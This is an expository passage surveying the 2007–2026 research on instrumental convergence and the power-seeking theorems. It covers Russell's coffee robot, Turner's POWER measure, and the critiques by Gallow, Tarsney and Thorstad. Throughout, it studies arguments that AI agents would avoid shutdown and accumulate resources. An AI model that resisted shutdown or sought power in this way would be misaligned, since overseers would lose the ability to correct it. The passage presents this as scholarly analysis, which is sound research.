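Garrabrant's 2021 paper listed embedded agency under applications and future work, which was fair. Logical induction had partially answered Good's question about uncertainty in mathematics, but none of the three theories had settled any of the questions in *Embedded Agency* about agents themselves.

The program that takes the $5 shows why, because correcting it requires an account of what would happen if an agent did something that it provably won't do. Garrabrant and colleagues had listed the ability to answer such questions among their 17 requirements, and in 2016 they described its status as interesting but unclear. Cartesian frames don't help, because they start from a set of options among which the agent can freely choose, and it is disputed whether an agent that knows its own program has such options. Finite factored sets describe which facts come before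 which others, but their definitions don't mark any of those facts as a choice.

The theories also provide no way to identify which parts of a physical system are agents, or for Emmy to check that a cleverer successor will keep her goals. The closest result is that a logical inductor trusts its own later prices, but this covers only a single reasoner that keeps running the same method. Garrabrant's stated goal for his posts on frames was to set up a language for discussing such problems, and by that standard the relevant evidence is how many people have adopted it. Up to 2024 few had, and most of those already belonged to the community he wrote it for.

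## The power-seeking theorems, 2019 to 2023

Garrabrant's theories describe what an agent can do, but not what it will do. In another line of work, the options are already known, as in a Markov decision process, and the question is which of them would suit most goals. That question came from a dispute about AI that dates to 2007.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro began the dispute with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the case for self-protection to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stop people from turning it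 off.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might place no value on its own existence, but it can count more sand if it continues to exist. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we would not say they have a drive to do it.

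Sceptics still thought that the argument attributed human drives to machines. In a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems did not evolve and so do not need one.

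Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered them in an online debate that the website Parlons Futur reposted. He described an MDP in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, someone might switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling that person. The best policy is to disable the person, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards.

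Russell's example shows that one goal can have this effect, but the thesis covers a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, made this complaint about both sides in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout. He said they should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective. The older form of the dispute has continued. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a sceptical writer asks Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, and Hinton answers with the argument about subgoals.

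### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to turn the thesis into mathematics. (They published the final version in 2021.) They took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP a reward function R can represent a goal, and V*_R(s, γ), the best value attainable from state s, measures how well an agent can achieve that goal from there. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full amount, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

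POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent gets whatever it does. A reward of r on every later step adds up to γr/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total back into an amount per step.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the better of the two. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. If the agent can visit the other state but has to come straight back, it can collect that state's reward only on every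 other step. The POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

These values match the everyday idea that having more choices means having more power. Another result also matches it. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo in one step.

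An earlier measure, empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. This is Shannon's channel capacity, with the agent's actions as the input. Turner and colleagues objected that the user has to choose n, and gave an example in which the result keeps alternating between even and odd n, however large n gets. POWER needs a discount rate γ instead, but it changes continuously with γ and converges as γ approaches 1.

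POWER also depends on the distribution D over reward functions, and this choice matters much more. If D assigns all probability to the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 otherwise, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for statements that hold for most distributions, which required a precise definition of "most".

### Six ways to hand out three rewards

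The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy the strict reverse. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member has one ballot. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions.

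The smallest interesting case has one shutdown state and two other states where a robot can stay for good, such as a kitchen and a workshop. The robot's reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, to these three states.

| Shutdown | Kitchen | Workshop | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
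| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Workshop |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Workshop |

For any three distinct rewards, four of the six permutations favour avoiding shutdown. With k other places to stay, shutdown is best in only one of every k + 1 permutations, because it has to be assigned the highest reward.

One can reach the same result without listing every row. In any row where shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, and swapping it with the workshop's instead makes the workshop best. Each row that favours shutdown therefore leads to two rows that favour survival, and no row comes up twice. All the theorems that follow depend on this kind of pairing.

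### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9, the main result that covers every discount rate, compares two actions, one of which leads to a larger set of possible futures. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where each path leads to a hallway, then a front room, then a back room. On the right, it can stay in either room. On the left, it can stay in the front room, but if it enters the back room it must return at once. The futures on the right then contain a copy of the futures on the left, plus one in which the robot settles in the back room.

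1. Suppose that some reward function makes left strictly better than right.
2. Exchange the rewards of the two hallways, of the two front rooms and of the two back rooms.
3. Everything the robot could do on the left, it can now do on the right for the same total. Everything it can now do on the left, it could previously do on the right, and those totals were all lower than the best on the left. So right is now strictly better.
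4. The same exchange undoes itself, so two different reward functions never lead to the same partner.

Each reward function in an orbit that favors left can be paired with its own reward function that favors right, so no orbit has more reward functions favoring left than right. Some orbits have more favoring right, since some reward functions make it uniquely best to settle in the back room on the right. Proposition 6.9 generalizes this to any MDP in which the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking one of the two actions. It also shows that the action with more futures leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, provided that the other action does not lead back to the fork.

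Turner and colleagues admit that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. If the left had a balcony that the right lacked, perhaps neither side would contain a copy of the other, and then the proposition would not apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise concludes that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power.

### Where patient agents end up

Theorem 6.13 requires less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, only long-run behaviour matters, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Suppose that one set of these long-run behaviours contains a copy of another, and that none of the states involved appears in any other long-run behaviour worth considering. Then, for most reward functions, the first set is at least as likely as the second to contain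 the best behaviour.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also stay forever in another state, then for most reward functions the best long-run behaviour is at least as likely to be something other than staying in the first state as to be staying there. With a third such state, the reverse statement fails. This gives the four votes out of six in the table above.

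The corollary holds for any resting state, including shutdown. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle forever on one particular tile, though it may well cross that tile. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter it. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids shutdown completely. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost is waiting on the player's left and thousands of other endings remain available on the right, most reward functions favour going right, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

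Optimal policies do not always seek POWER, so POWER is not simply defined as whatever they seek. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to only 2/3, yet north is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3. This happens, for instance, if the northern road leads to a room where the agent can stay, with two more resting places beyond it, while the north-eastern road leads straight to those two. The northern room offers three choices, but two times out of three the best place is one of the other two, and going through the room is then a detour. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general claim, though optimal policies do tend to seek POWER under the conditions of the theorems.

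### Limits of the count

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues pointed out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to carry over, but did not prove it. The theorems' conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so they do not establish what happens when an environment is only nearly symmetric. POWER covers only the agent's own options, and Turner and colleagues did not claim to understand when seeking it takes power away from others.

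The most important assumption may be the count, which gives every permutation of the rewards the same weight, although some are far more likely than others to describe a real system's goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. With 999 other places to stay, only one permutation in a thousand favours shutdown, but a designer who wants a machine that shuts down on request is looking for that one. LeCun's reply to Russell is about what designers would choose, so the theorem doesn't refute it. Turner and colleagues suggest that specifying the members of an orbit that avoid bad behaviour may be hard, but that is a claim about engineering and needs separate evidence.

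The sceptics' complaint that predictions of power-seeking project human drives onto machines does not apply to the theorem. Nothing in an MDP represents an instinct or a wish to dominate, yet the tendency to seek power still follows from the structure of the environment.

### From optimal to retargetable

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. A decision procedure now takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between a set of outcomes A and a larger set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every θ for which it favours A into one for which it favours B. If n permutations do this, and they never produce the same parameter twice or one outside the permitted set, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters lead the procedure to favour B as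 to favour A. The proof repeats the pairing argument, but matches each parameter that leads to A with n that lead to B instead of one.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the range of such procedures with a simplified Pac-Man that has three endings: death, a cherry and an apple. The table shows how several procedures choose for each of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings.

| How the agent chooses | Favours survival | Favours death | Tie |
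|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random, with odds that rise steeply with reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Chooses at random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always dies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last procedure is not retargetable, since changing the rewards never changes what it does. The agent that minimizes reward avoids death as often as the one that maximizes it, because two of the three endings require survival and the lowest reward is as likely as the highest to fall on one of them. The result therefore covers many more systems than the theorem about optimal policies did, but it has less to do with agency, since an agent that picks an ending at random satisfies it too.

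### Montezuma's Revenge

A tougher illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. Early learning algorithms did very badly at it because points are rare. The player starts at the top of a ladder with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If an agent takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many permutations of the rewards lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose down.

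Suppose, though, that the agent will die unless it goes down. If rewards are assigned to actions, most permutations still lead the agent to do something else, and it dies. If they are assigned to the states the agent can reach later, most reward functions make survival optimal, so the agent goes down. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction and regard retargeting over final outcomes as the more worrying kind. But it means that the direction of the tendency depends on what is permuted, so anyone applying the theorem first has to decide what a goal assigns rewards to.

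For the rest of the game they consider what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can have more combinations of points and items outside. An agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen will therefore leave the first room for the great majority of permutations. The permutations for which it leaves outnumber those for which it stays by at least the ratio between the two numbers of screens, rounded down.

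Nobody trains agents by searching through every possible final screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also discuss learning algorithms, though less formally. They give the agent a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, so it is not retargetable. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and learn to fetch a sword. If some rewards kept it in the first room with only a key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave to get the sword. However, it could finish with both, so any positive values should make it leave. From this they conjecture that more capable training methods are more retargetable, and hence more likely to produce agents that seek power. They call this speculation, and an argument about one game is weak support for it.

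The paper lists three situations in which its results give no cause for concern. The AI's interests may match people's, as when people want a robot mapmaker to keep itself from being deactivated. Its decisions may not be retargetable at all, or they may be retargetable only over actions. A footnote adds that training on a reward function does not ensure that the trained system pursues that reward.

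### Agents that have been through training

A trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on, so counting reward functions reveals little about the agent unless one knows which goals training allows. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore restricts the count to the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

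Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down. The agent can also reach several other states that it can return to repeatedly. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the 2019 model a shut-down agent keeps collecting it forever.

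1. Suppose that the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any state that the agent can visit often enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than 1.
2. Exchange the reward for shutdown with the reward for one such state. The agent can now collect the high reward repeatedly, while shutdown pays the low one once, so shutdown is no longer best.
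3. Training never reached either state, so, they argue, the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.
4. If n states meet the condition in step 1, this gives n different partners for every goal that favours shutdown. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, a reward of 8 for shutdown beats a reward of 0.5 in a room the agent can enter at once and stay in, because the room's rewards add up to 10 × 0.5 = 5. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 80 and shutdown 0.5. At this discount rate, any place the agent can reach within 22 steps and then never leave meets the condition. If there are nine such places, avoiding shutdown is better under at least 90% of the goals in each orbit.

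Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- the agent learns a goal in training;
- that goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- rewards are never negative;
- the discount rate is high;
- the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The result depends heavily on the ban on negative rewards. Suppose that shutdown and two rooms have rewards of −1, −2 and −3 in any order, with the same discount rate of 0.9. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so its total is at least −3, while staying in even the better room gives a discounted total of at most −10. All six permutations therefore favour shutdown. In the 2019 model, where a shut-down agent keeps collecting its reward, four of the six favour survival. The conclusion therefore depends on how the model represents shutdown.

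Step 3 also relies on assumptions the proof doesn't state. If an untried action in training would have led to one of the new states, a high reward there could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, in which case the new goal would not be training-compatible. And if developers include shutdown in training, its reward can no longer be varied freely, so the exchange isn't available.

The assumption of a random draw now plays much the same role as the uniform count did in 2019. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training limits the possible goals only through the states it visits, and they treat all the remaining goals as equally likely. Real training might favour simple goals, or goals close to those the system already had, and the theorem gives no way to find out. Krakovna and Kramar asked for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

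## What the power-seeking theorems were found to show, 2023 to 2026

The power-seeking theorems compare how many goals in an orbit give an agent reason to avoid shutdown with how many give it reason to accept shutdown. Drawing a conclusion about a machine someone might build also requires a view of how it gets its goals. Several philosophers have examined this step since 2023, and Turner himself has come to doubt part of it.

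### Desires drawn at random

Bostrom argued that because survival and resources would help most agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. What an agent pursues depends on what it would have to give up, the risk of failure and the alternatives.

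Gallow therefore studied whole decisions by an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He gave each possible world a number for how much Sia wants it, drawing each number independently from a distribution symmetric around a mean shared by all the worlds. The worlds are detailed enough to record what Sia did. Gallow doubts whether a trained machine would get its desires this way, but he grants Bostrom the assumption for the sake of argument.

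Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one would give her more power. When she has more than two options, or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

One is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, another to a coin toss between two worlds, and a third to one of four equally likely worlds. If the values of the worlds are random, the average of several is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so the act with the known result is the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. If the values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the three acts' chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

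Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two worlds. If she changes them, she gets a third world, in which she has new desires and prize a. When the values her current desires assign to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, the third world is the best only one time in three.

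Finally, an agent whose desires are chosen at random tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, she takes the first only if she wants it more than any of the other nine. The chance of that is one in ten.

The last bias looks most like power-seeking, but Gallow shows that it can lead Sia to risk her life. In his example she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. Even with a limit of two rounds and normally distributed desires, the safe option is best only about 36% of the time, so Sia is more likely to play. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to pick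 either.

Gallow's even odds depend on drawing the strength of Sia's desire for each world independently. A world in which she has a factory and a thousand paperclips is then no more likely to please her than one in which she has neither. If she instead cared only about the number of paperclips, anything that helped to make them would attract her, and the odds would no longer be even. His result is a good answer to anyone who claims to assume nothing about a machine's goals, but a weaker one to someone who expects those goals to concern things in the world, such as paperclips.

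### When one position gives more power than another

Christian Tarsney defends more of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes, and cares only about the outcome. He measures the power of a position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there. He draws the agent's utilities at random. Every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, no range of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

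If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also offers every lottery that differs slightly from those in the second, any agent that is not completely indifferent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore choose the first position, and will accept some small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power may give roughly this kind of advantage.

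Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival leaves it no worse off and may bring something better. This argument does not work for Gallow's Sia, who might dislike doing nothing, whereas Tarsney's agent has no preferences about its own conduct. He admits that agents with such preferences might refuse power in particular cases, but he suspects that, if we know nothing about them, they are no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

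Few real choices meet these conditions, since most close off some possibilities that others leave open. Tarsney proved that no broader measure can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the rest at one sixth. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent, counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

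| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would be satisfied with every outcome but one wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent that would be satisfied with only one outcome wants the best possible chance of getting it. Goals can be drawn at random from a distribution that makes nearly all agents the first kind, or from one that makes nearly all of them the second, and both distributions satisfy Tarsney's conditions. We therefore can't tell which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the goals.

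An important exception is an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever it wants, it could do no better in any other position. Power close to absolute is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more if some future AI system has a real chance of such power, and much less if every system has strong rivals and must give up a lot to seek power. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

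### From staying on to taking over

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad raised five objections to using such theorems as evidence that AI may cause a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he made three objections to Turner's theorems. Two came from the earlier paper, which had only touched on the third, about permutations.

Thorstad calls his most general objection premise shifting. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue something so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner's theorems show at most that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown and keep their options open. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.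 Avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

An older theorem, proved by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, does concern resources. In their model, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent collects resources and adds up the value it places on each region. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever they let it do better elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. The proof does not involve counting goals, but Thorstad points out that the model does not specify how much weight the agent gives each region. If designers gave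 the region where people live a large weight, the agent would bring resources into it.

Premise shifting is a fair objection to anyone who infers a catastrophe from the theorems alone. But resistance to shutdown would matter even in a machine with no wider ambitions, because people switch machines off to correct ordinary mistakes. The theorems bear directly on this smaller worry, so it matters whether counting goals is a sound way to assess it.

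### Ten ways to count sheep

Thorstad objects that the threat is not durable, because a simple change to the environment removes it. In the standard example, shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. He replaces it with Dreamland, a network of states that stand for harmless activities such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland.

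The robot that can shut down or settle in the kitchen or the workshop illustrates this. If the three states have different rewards, avoiding shutdown is best in four of the six permutations. If ten dream states replace shutdown, and the robot can stay in any of them forever, it has twelve places to settle, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Entering Dreamland is then best in 10 of 12 cases. The kitchen and the workshop have not changed, but the share of permutations in which the robot prefers them has fallen from 67% to 17%. With m dream states, the share that favours Dreamland is m/(m + 2), which is half when m = 2.

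Suppose instead that the robot does not care which sheep it counts, so that all ten dream states always have the same reward. There are again only three rewards, and Dreamland is best in two of their six permutations. The theorem is true in both versions, but whether most goals favour Dreamland depends on whether the modeller treats counting different sheep as different states, much as the value of universal intelligence depends on the reference machine.

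Thorstad poses a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much the same, its behaviour does not depend on how many states there are, so we cannot infer that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

Defenders can reply that states outside Dreamland differ in ways that many goals depend on. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants diamonds would go to different places, but neither would find what it wants in Dreamland. Retargeting such an agent from one thing to another, rather than from one state to another, therefore changes where it goes in the outside world but never makes Dreamland its best choice. This is a reasonable ground for expecting agents to avoid shutdown, but the argument now depends on a claim about what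 goals are like, which does not follow from the symmetry of the rewards.

Defenders can also question Dreamland as a safety measure. It works much better as an objection to counting states than as a proposal for controlling machines, because a real computer that counts sheep needs electricity and people can unplug it. If it cared about its sheep, it would have the same reason to protect its power supply as a robot that cared about the workshop. Thorstad's model rules this out by assuming that nothing can interrupt Dreamland.

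### Could the agent easily have wanted something else?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. He describes an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2. If the values of shutdown and a state in another room were swapped, the agent would go to that room. But we learn something about the agent from this only if it could easily have had the swapped values.

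Thorstad compares this with meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and one of the two ways to assign these values to the two acts favours robbery. If the list also includes blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime. Making the list longer does not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime.

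Turner and Tadepalli had speculated that an AI system might be different because training with different reward settings would instil different internal goals, so that training could lead to many members of an orbit. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they proved. Even if they are right, developers do not choose the settings at random.

Krakovna and Kramar gave a more specific answer by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training and treating those goals as equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this assumption is hard to state when infinitely many goals fit, and suggests limiting the rewards to a finite set of values. The assumption gives the permutations some relevance to a real agent, because several goals may fit the same training. But it does not solve the Dreamland problem. If the agent never saw the dream states, the kitchen or the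 workshop in training, every permutation of their rewards fits its training equally well, and the count is still 10 in 12.

The dispute therefore depends on what training does. Thorstad is optimistic because language models already show good moral understanding. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that the system understands what people value, but weak evidence of how it would act if it had something to gain. Thorstad made the same distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation in his 2024 paper, and argued that those who predict catastrophe must show that the motivation will be missing.

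### Turner's reservations

Turner still likes the mathematics, but he now thinks optimal policies are a misleading frame for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His main reason is that the 2021 version of the first paper treats reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the agent by strengthening whatever led to it. The resulting agent may care about something else, as the one in CoinRun did, and need not follow the policy that collects the most reward.

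Turner also thinks that the usual worries about machines that maximize utility are subtly misguided, and he hesitated to publicize his 2022 paper with Tadepalli in case it encouraged them. He still prefers that paper to the earlier one because it does not require agents to be optimal and, he thinks, has some chance of applying to realistic training. However, he says it makes a milder version of the earlier paper's mistake. He has since added disclaimers to the earlier paper.

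Turner still accepts part of the conclusion. He thinks the 2022 results are informative about the default incentives of systems that choose actions by how many diamonds or paperclips will result. His view is close to the best reply to Dreamland, since both assume that a system has goals about things in the world. By September 2024 he was no longer pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI.

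His criticism does not make the theorems false, because a reward function can also represent whatever an agent ends up wanting. On that reading, the theorems still need a separate account of which wants training produces, an account Thorstad also finds missing.

### What later work has built on the theorems

The most direct practical use of the theorems was POWERplay, software that Harris of the company Gladstone AI developed in 2022 (Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). It lets researchers measure the theorems' incentives in small simulated worlds, including worlds with several agents. These measurements show where the incentives lie, but not whether trained agents follow them.

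*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the probability that a policy results from a randomly chosen reward function. The paper also proposes this probability as a measure of retargetability, because a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable over many permutations. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) contrasts Turner's account, in which power is a means to reward, with one in which an agent seeks power because it is built to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. On the second account, even an AI scientist driven only by curiosity might seek power, regardless of how many reward functions would favour doing so.

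Clark cites the theorems as supporting evidence but avoids counting goals in his own argument. He considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. If people can override the agent, the chance that they will do so reduces how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, whatever the goal is, unless the goal itself depends on those people's welfare. Clark holds that Gallow's criticism of drawing goals at random does not apply to this argument, which does not do this. He concedes that the argument establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what an agent will do. It also excludes agents that are uncertain about their goals, and agents with the incomplete preferences that Thornley has proposed as a way to make machines accept shutdown. Whether AI systems regard their goals as settled is disputed, so Clark has replaced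 the assumption about random goals with another that needs evidence.

Someone could test the counting assumption by training many agents in the same environment, giving each a different permutation of the same rewards, and recording how many avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. If training picks evenly among the goals consistent with it, the share should be close to what Krakovna and Kramar's theorem predicts. If training favours some goals, the results would show which ones.

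This takes much more compute with language models, since each permutation needs its own training run. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses checkpoints, or saved copies, of the language model OLMo-3 as evidence. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Checkpoints can show whether a tendency strengthens during training, but finding out what the same model would have learned from permuted rewards requires training it on those rewards too.

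## Selection theorems and world models, 2021 to 2026

The power-seeking theorems start from an agent's goals. In 2021 John Wentworth, who had repaired the good regulator theorem earlier that year, proposed starting from a system's performance instead. Evolution, markets and machine learning all keep systems that perform well and discard others, and Wentworth wanted theorems about the systems that are kept. A selection theorem shows what internal structure or knowledge any system must have if it performs well enough on a given range of tasks.

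### From survival to structure

Wentworth asked for the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kinds of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. Wentworth similarly wanted to know whether a bacterium, a firm or a trained network must have beliefs and goals, and what those must be about. A theorem can help answer this without describing any process of selection. If every system that performs well has some property, then the systems that survive selection for performance have it too.

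A result John Kelly published in 1956 illustrates the idea. It concerns a gambler who can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on every toss maximizes expected winnings, but leaves the gambler with any money after ten tosses only 0.6% of the time. Staking a fifth of one's money each time makes it grow by about 2% per toss in the long run, and no other fraction does better. Among many gamblers who keep what they win, nearly all the money therefore ends up with those who stake about a fifth. These gamblers act as if they were maximizing the expected logarithm of their wealth, whatever they actually want.

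Kelly's theorem is about how the survivors behave, while most selection theorems proved since 2021 are about what they know. In particular, these theorems concern whether survivors must have a world model, meaning information from which one can at least approximately recover the dynamics of their environment.

### Agents that adapt to change

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved such a theorem in 2024. They modelled the environment as a causal diagram in which an agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the other variables. They then considered shifts, which are interventions on those variables or random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. If it chooses the best policy under every such shift, its policies determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of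 all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model.

The theorem has two main assumptions besides good performance. The agent's decision must not affect the variables its utility depends on, and the best decision must differ between some of the possible environments, since otherwise the agent could ignore its surroundings. The theorem also excludes rare coincidences, such as two influences that cancel exactly.

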